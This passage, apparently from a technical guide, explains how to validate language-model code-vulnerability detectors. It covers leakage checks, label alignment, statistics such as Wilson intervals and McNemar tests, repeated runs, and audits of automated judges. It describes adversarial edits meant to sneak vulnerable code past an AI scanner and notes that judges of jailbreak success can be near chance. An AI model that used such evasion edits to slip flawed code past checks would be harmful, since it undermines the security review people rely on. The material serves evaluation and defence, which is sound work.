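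Claude Sonnet 4, using an agent program called SWE-agent, correctly dismissed 21 of the 22 false alarms and wrongly dismissed one real problem. Its F1 was 95.5%, with false alarms counted as the cases to detect. On the public OWASP programs, the same agent wrongly dismissed 22% of the real vulnerabilities. Leakage would normally improve results on the public test, but most of the errors there involved weaknesses, such as poor encryption, that the newer alerts didn't cover.

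Xiong and Zhang call the newer test "contamination-free", which is true of the labels but not necessarily of the code. As with VentiVul, the projects are older than the fixes, so the model's training data may include some of the flagged code.

Their other experiments suggest that the agent wasn't simply remembering answers. When they let it open only the file with the alert, its accuracy fell from 96% to 44%, and every answer that was no longer correct had changed to "unknown". An agent that had memorised the answers wouldn't have needed the other files. The sample is small, though. The agent caught 21 of 22 false alarms, which gives a 95% interval of 78% to 99% for the true detection rate.

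## How to run a validation across datasets and attacks

Published guidance covers much of the groundwork for this kind of validation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) introduces a draft guide with three stages: defining the objective and selecting tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers the first two stages but leaves out adversarial testing, which the procedure below includes.

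1. State the claim and the threat model.
2. Choose datasets that differ in source, labelling and date.
3. Align their labels.
4. Fix the prompts and thresholds before looking at the target data.
5. Run every model on every dataset.
6. Edit harmful and harmless inputs alike.
7. Check that the edits are valid.
8. Report every result.

### Decisions to make before the first run

The claim should be specific enough that a result could contradict it. For example, "Model B distinguishes vulnerable C functions from safe ones better than model A on projects that neither was tuned on, and remains better when a contributor changes names and comments." In the matching threat model, a contributor wants vulnerable code to pass a scan, must keep the program working, and can't see the language model's internal values.

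The threat model should also limit the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 89% of the time. Attempts on the same function are rarely independent, so the real figure is usually lower, but testing only one attempt can still greatly understate the risk.

A second dataset adds little if its creators used the same public fixes and the same labelling rule as the first. A public dataset pairs well with hand-labelled functions from the team's own code. Functions newer than the model's training cutoff also help check for leakage. If the two datasets differ in source, labelling and date, the test can show that a score falls but not why. A third dataset that differs from the first in only one of these respects can help narrow down the cause.

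Datasets often use different labels for the same vulnerability. One may have separate labels for writing outside a buffer (CWE-787) and reading outside one (CWE-125), while another has only the broader CWE-119, which covers both. Testers can relabel the first two as CWE-119 and should report how many functions they dropped because no common label fitted. They also need to check what each dataset counts as "safe", since one may use fixed versions of vulnerable functions and another unrelated code.

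Next, the testers should set the prompts and thresholds on development data from the first source and keep them unchanged for the second dataset. Suppose a model gives each function a risk score, and the testers choose the cut-off that produces ten false alarms per 100 safe functions. If the same cut-off produces 40 on the second dataset, they should report the increase, because adjusting the cut-off would hide it. Testers should avoid what Atif and Ali did, which was to choose features based on how the features scored on the target network.

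Whether all models should get the same prompt depends on the claim being tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises using the same scoring criteria for every model but allows different prompts when the aim is to measure each model's best performance. In that case, testers should give each model the same amount of tuning and record every change and its effect.

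Testers also need to record the exact model. Evertz and colleagues recommend noting the version or access date and, for open models, the quantization level, which is how coarsely the software rounds the model's parameters to save memory. Input length also matters, since about 49% of the vulnerable functions in Evertz and colleagues' tests were longer than 512 tokens and 29% were longer than 1,024.

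### Running the models and editing the inputs

For each score in the matrix, the testers should save one record per answer, with the function, its project, the model version, the run, the edit and the full output. They will need these records to compare two models function by function later. Refusals and answers in the wrong format need their own category, because counting them as "safe" would make a model that refuses to answer look like one that misses flaws.

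The edits should go into safe functions as well as vulnerable ones, to reveal a detector that flags anything odd.

Some published edits change what code does, even though they are described as preserving its meaning. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, found 94 edits described this way in 28 publications. They implemented 39 of these from four publications and checked up to 20 edited functions for each by hand. Of the 39 edits, 23 changed what the code did. An edit may work on most functions and fail on a few, so this isn't the share of faulty functions in earlier studies, but it is a good reason to check an edit before reusing it.

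Twenty functions is also a small sample, so even if all 20 are correct, the edit could still be faulty in up to about 16% of cases. Building and running the program gives better evidence. Zhu and colleagues did this, but acknowledge that their checks don't guarantee equivalence. When a check finds a faulty edit, the testers should repair it and run the models again, or remove that function from every model's results.

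### An invented example

Suppose two models each read two datasets of 100 vulnerable and 100 safe functions. The testers then edit the vulnerable functions in the first dataset. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 1 after edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, vulnerable functions detected | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Model A, false alarms | 10 | 40 | 10 (not edited) |
| Model A, balanced accuracy | 90% | 60% | 60% |
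| Model B, vulnerable functions detected | 80 | 75 | 64 |
| Model B, false alarms | 15 | 20 | 15 (not edited) |
| Model B, balanced accuracy | 82.5% | 77.5% | 74.5% |

Model A's balanced accuracy on the first dataset, for example, is (0.90 + 1 − 0.10) / 2 = 90%. If the functions that each model still detects are all ones it detected before, the conditional attack success rates are

- model A: (90 − 30) / 90 = 67%
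- model B: (80 − 64) / 80 = 20%

Model A leads by 7.5 points on the first dataset, so an evaluator who used only that dataset would recommend it. Model B leads by 17.5 points on the second dataset and by 14.5 after the edits.

The last column is provisional because the safe functions are unedited. If making the same edits to them raised model B's false alarms from 15 to 50 and left model A's at 10, model B's balanced accuracy would fall to 57% and model A would be ahead again.

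The two attack success rates also have different denominators. Before the edits, model A detected 90 vulnerable functions and model B detected 80, and they weren't all the same functions. The counts after the edits are easier to compare because both are out of the same 100 vulnerable functions. Model A detected 30 and model B detected 64. If the test used several edits, complete resistance would also show how many detections survive all of them.

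Faulty edits would change these figures. If a reviewer checked the edits by hand and found that they had removed the flaw from ten of the functions that model A stopped flagging, those ten would no longer count, and the attack success rate against model A would be 50 / 80 = 62.5%.

### The interval around 60 out of 100

Model A detected 60 of the 100 vulnerable functions in the second dataset. Another 100 functions from the same source would probably give a somewhat different number. The Wilson interval estimates the range of true rates that fit the result. If p is the observed share, n the number of functions and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, then

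interval = (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 60 out of 100, the Wilson interval is 50% to 69%. The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives almost the same result here but fails near 0% and 100%. If a model catches all 100 functions, the familiar formula gives an interval of zero width, while Wilson's gives 96% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the familiar formula on simulated data with true accuracies spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests.

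Testing four times as many functions roughly halves the width of the confidence interval. At a rate of 60%, the 95% interval extends about 19 percentage points either way with 25 functions, 10 with 100 and 5 with 400.

The Wilson interval also covers only one kind of uncertainty. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The Wilson interval is for the second, but only for questions from the same source. Model A's detection rate on the first dataset has an interval of 83% to 94%, but its rate on the second dataset was 60%, which no formula could have predicted from the first dataset alone.

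### Comparing two models on the same functions

Model B detected 75 of the same 100 functions, with an interval of 66% to 82%. The two intervals overlap, but the models may still differ. Because both models read the same functions, the testers can count only the functions that one model detected and the other missed. The table shows two ways these totals could arise.

| | Models mostly agree | Models often disagree |
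|---|---|---|
| Both detect | 55 | 35 |
| Only model A detects | 5 | 25 |
| Only model B detects | 20 | 40 |
| Neither detects | 20 | 0 |
| McNemar mid-p value | 0.0025 | 0.064 |
| 95% interval for model B's lead | 5 to 24 points | −1 to 30 points |

McNemar's test measures how unlikely a split such as 5 to 20 would be if each model were equally likely to win each disagreement. Model B leads by 15 points in both cases, but the evidence for it is strong in the first and inconclusive in the second, so the testers need the individual answers.

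The intervals in the last row use the Bonett-Price method. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared methods on simulated and real test results and recommends Bonett-Price, together with the mid-p version of McNemar's test, for yes-or-no scores on fewer than 100 items. The testers should compare false alarms the same way.

Making many comparisons produces false discoveries. Eight models form 28 pairs, so at the usual 5% threshold, testers can expect one or two pairs to appear different even if all eight models are equally good. They can name one main comparison in advance or correct for multiple tests.

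### Functions that belong together

These formulas assume that the functions are independent. Functions from the same project often share a style and the same kinds of mistake, and several edited versions of one function are even more alike. If each group has m members and r is the correlation between results within a group, then

effective number of functions = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If a test uses 100 functions, five from each of 20 projects, and results within the same project have a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is about 45. The confidence interval around a 60% result then widens from 50–69% to about 46–73%.

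*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured this effect on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the grouping of questions by passage roughly tripled the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the average score. The test was therefore about as informative as 1,000 independent questions.

A common remedy is to resample whole groups. For a dataset with 40 projects, the steps are:

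1. Draw 40 projects at random, allowing repeats.
2. Include every function and edited version from each project drawn.
3. Recalculate both models' scores and the difference between them.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

For hacking exercises, a group consists of the original exercise and all its variants and runs. The Evolve-CTF test had 24,960 runs but only 16 exercises, so another run on an existing exercise adds much less information than a new exercise would.

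Resampling works poorly with few groups. Arawjo found that it usually gave intervals that were too narrow on tests with fewer than 100 items. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small grouped tests, the grouped standard errors that Miller recommends also gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model of the groups was accurate. With a dozen projects, the testers should use such a model or list each project's result, so that readers can tell whether one project accounts for the whole difference.

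### Repeated runs

A model can also give different answers to the same input. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, measured this with 350 real attack reports averaging 3,009 words. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2, all now superseded. In one task, the models extracted facts from a report, such as the attacking group and the vulnerabilities it used. In the other, they supplied facts about a group from its name and a short description.

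The researchers ran each input ten times with a fixed random seed and a temperature of 0, which tells the model to pick the most likely next token. The scores varied even though these settings should keep variation to a minimum. The intervals for the average score were up to 2 points wide for extraction and up to 6 points wide for the other task, where Gemini's recall for vulnerabilities was between 19% and 25%.

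These intervals describe only the variation between runs, so they can make a small test look far more precise than it is. With worked examples in the prompt, Gemini's score for identifying attack campaigns had an interval of 73% to 74%. But Mezzi and colleagues set aside only 30% of the reports for testing, about 105, and a different sample of that size could easily have changed the score by eight points in either direction.

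The total number of detections can also stay similar across runs while the answers for individual functions change. Two runs that each detect 60 of 100 vulnerable functions could disagree on as many as 80 of them. For a team deciding what to fix, the share of functions that get the same answer in every run is more useful than the variation in the total.

The model's confidence is not a good substitute for repeated runs. Mezzi and colleagues calculated GPT-4o's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to its own words. For the vulnerabilities it extracted, this confidence differed from its accuracy by 28 points on average.

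The uncertainty in a score comes partly from the choice of questions and partly from the model's inconsistency on each one, and repeated runs reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two runs per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third compared with one run, four cut it by half, and no number of runs could cut it by more than two-thirds. After a few runs, money is better spent on testing new functions.

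Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce this noise. In another of his examples, a temperature of 0 makes the model give the same answer to a given question on every run, but the variance of the score is no lower than with one ordinary run, and repeated runs can no longer reduce it. The test should use the settings the team will use in practice.

### When another model does the scoring

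Fixed answers such as "vulnerable" or a captured flag are easy to score automatically. Written explanations of a flaw are harder to score, and testers often have another language model judge them. The judge's mistakes then affect the score, and an attack may also affect the judge.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) audited automated judges used to test whether attacks make models give harmful answers. The researchers and paid labellers rated 6,642 answers from four models under five kinds of attack. They compared four automated judges with these ratings on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. The judges' accuracy was often close to chance. One judge was right about 45% of the time on one model's answers and 58% on another's.

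In the audit, people labelled only answers that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The audit is therefore good evidence that judges fail on the answers that decide an attack's success rate, but it doesn't measure their accuracy on all answers. The 45% and 58% come from unaltered requests, so the attacks can't be the only cause of the errors. The audit tested older open judges on harmful content, so judges of code or vulnerability reports need their own check.

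The audit corrects an attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. This removes false successes but doesn't add the successes that the judge missed. Suppose a judge counts 60 of 100 attacks as successful, and we estimate from hand checks that 75% of those 60 were real successes and that 10% of the other 40 were too. Correcting for both kinds of error gives 60 × 0.75 + 40 × 0.10 = 49 successes, while multiplying by precision alone gives 45.

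Using several judges doesn't solve the problem, because in the audit they sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. According to Arawjo's simulations, high average agreement with people isn't enough either, because a judge may favour one model's style and so make models appear to differ when they don't.

Arawjo recommends a method called prediction-powered inference, which uses a small random sample of human labels to correct the judge. In its simplest form,

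corrected rate = judge's rate on all outputs + (human rate − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

Suppose a judge labels 70% of 1,000 programs insecure. On 50 of those programs, chosen at random, the judge labels 72% insecure and human reviewers label 58% insecure. The judge's rate is 14 percentage points too high on this sample, so the corrected rate for the full set is 70 − 14 = 56%. The interval around this estimate must account for the small number of human labels.

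He advises at least 30 human labels for each condition. Here, that means labeling 30 verdicts for each model on each dataset before the edits and another 30 after, because the judge may make different mistakes on edited code. The sample must be random and include verdicts of both kinds. Thirty labels can reveal that a judge is bad but are too few to confirm that it is good, since 27 correct verdicts out of 30 are consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 74% to 97%.

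If an attack's reported success depends on a few dozen changed verdicts, someone should read them all. Very high success rates and results that reverse a ranking also justify a complete check by hand.

### Combining the results

In the invented example, the average balanced accuracy on the two unedited datasets is 75% for model A and 80% for model B. An average suits a team that knows what mix of code it will scan and faces no deliberate attack, provided the weights match that mix. With those weights, model A scores higher than model B only if more than 70% of the code resembles the first dataset.

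The worst result is more useful when an attacker can choose the input, such as when contributors want to get past a scan. With the edited functions included, the lowest balanced accuracy is 60% for model A and 74.5% for model B. Worst results are comparable only between models given the same tests. One badly labelled dataset can also determine the worst result for every model.

Publishing the full table is best because readers have different needs. For example, a team whose code is 3% vulnerable could use the rates on the second dataset to calculate that about 4% of model A's alarms and 10% of model B's would be correct. The team couldn't calculate this from just an average or a minimum.

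A simple average is especially misleading when datasets differ in difficulty. A model tested only on an easy dataset, with a score of 90%, would rank above one that scored 92% on the same dataset and 60% on a harder one, because the second model's average is 76%. Gains of the same size can also mean different things, since raising a score from 94% to 99% removes five-sixths of the errors, while raising it from 50% to 55% removes a tenth.

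Wrong labels can make a dataset seem difficult as well. If a share e of both the vulnerable and the safe labels in a balanced dataset is wrong at random, a detector with true accuracy b will score

measured accuracy = e + b(1 − 2e)

If 20% of a dataset's labels are wrong, a detector that is right 90% of the time scores 74%, and a true difference of 10 points between two detectors shrinks to 6. Averaging scores from this dataset with scores from a clean one would mix the detectors' errors with the labellers'.

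It is safer to compare the models within each dataset first, then combine the differences with weights chosen in advance. NIST also describes statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty and each language model's ability, and it demonstrated them with results from 22 language models. A team comparing two language models would have much less data for estimating difficulty, so the full table is more practical.

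### Costs and where a small team should start

Suppose the testers in the example applied five edits to all 200 functions in the first dataset and ran three rounds of the whole test. Each model would give 1,400 answers per round, making 8,400 in total for both models. That is affordable for short functions. If each answer required an agent run at roughly $10, the price AISI paid for long hacking tasks, the total would be about $84,000.

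Human time may cost more than running the models. Checking 20 functions for each of the five edits takes about 17 hours at ten minutes per function. Running everything once and repeating only a random subset saves money and still gives an estimate of the variation between runs. Editing only the functions whose flaws a model originally detected also saves money, but it would miss cases where an edit helps the model find a flaw it had overlooked.

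Very small tests are rarely worth the savings. Arawjo compared eight prompts for sorting support requests, using 120 requests with known answers. When he drew 20 at random and picked the prompt that scored highest on them, he missed the best prompt 43% of the time. A proper statistical comparison ruled out the worst prompt only 3% of the time with 20 requests, but 97% of the time with 80.

A small team should start with about 50 vulnerable functions from its own code and the fixed version of each, and check the labels by hand. That sample is large enough to show a fall in the detection rate from 90% to 60%, but not a five-point difference. The team can then run its current model with its usual prompt, count detections and false alarms, and read every error. Free software such as Arawjo's evalstats or *evalci* (2026) can calculate confidence intervals and paired comparisons.

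Next, the team should rename variables and remove comments in all 100 functions, which requires no access to the model's internal values. If these edits change many answers, the model isn't reliable enough, and the team can skip the attacks that take more work. If few answers change and outsiders can submit code, the team should run attacks designed against its own model.
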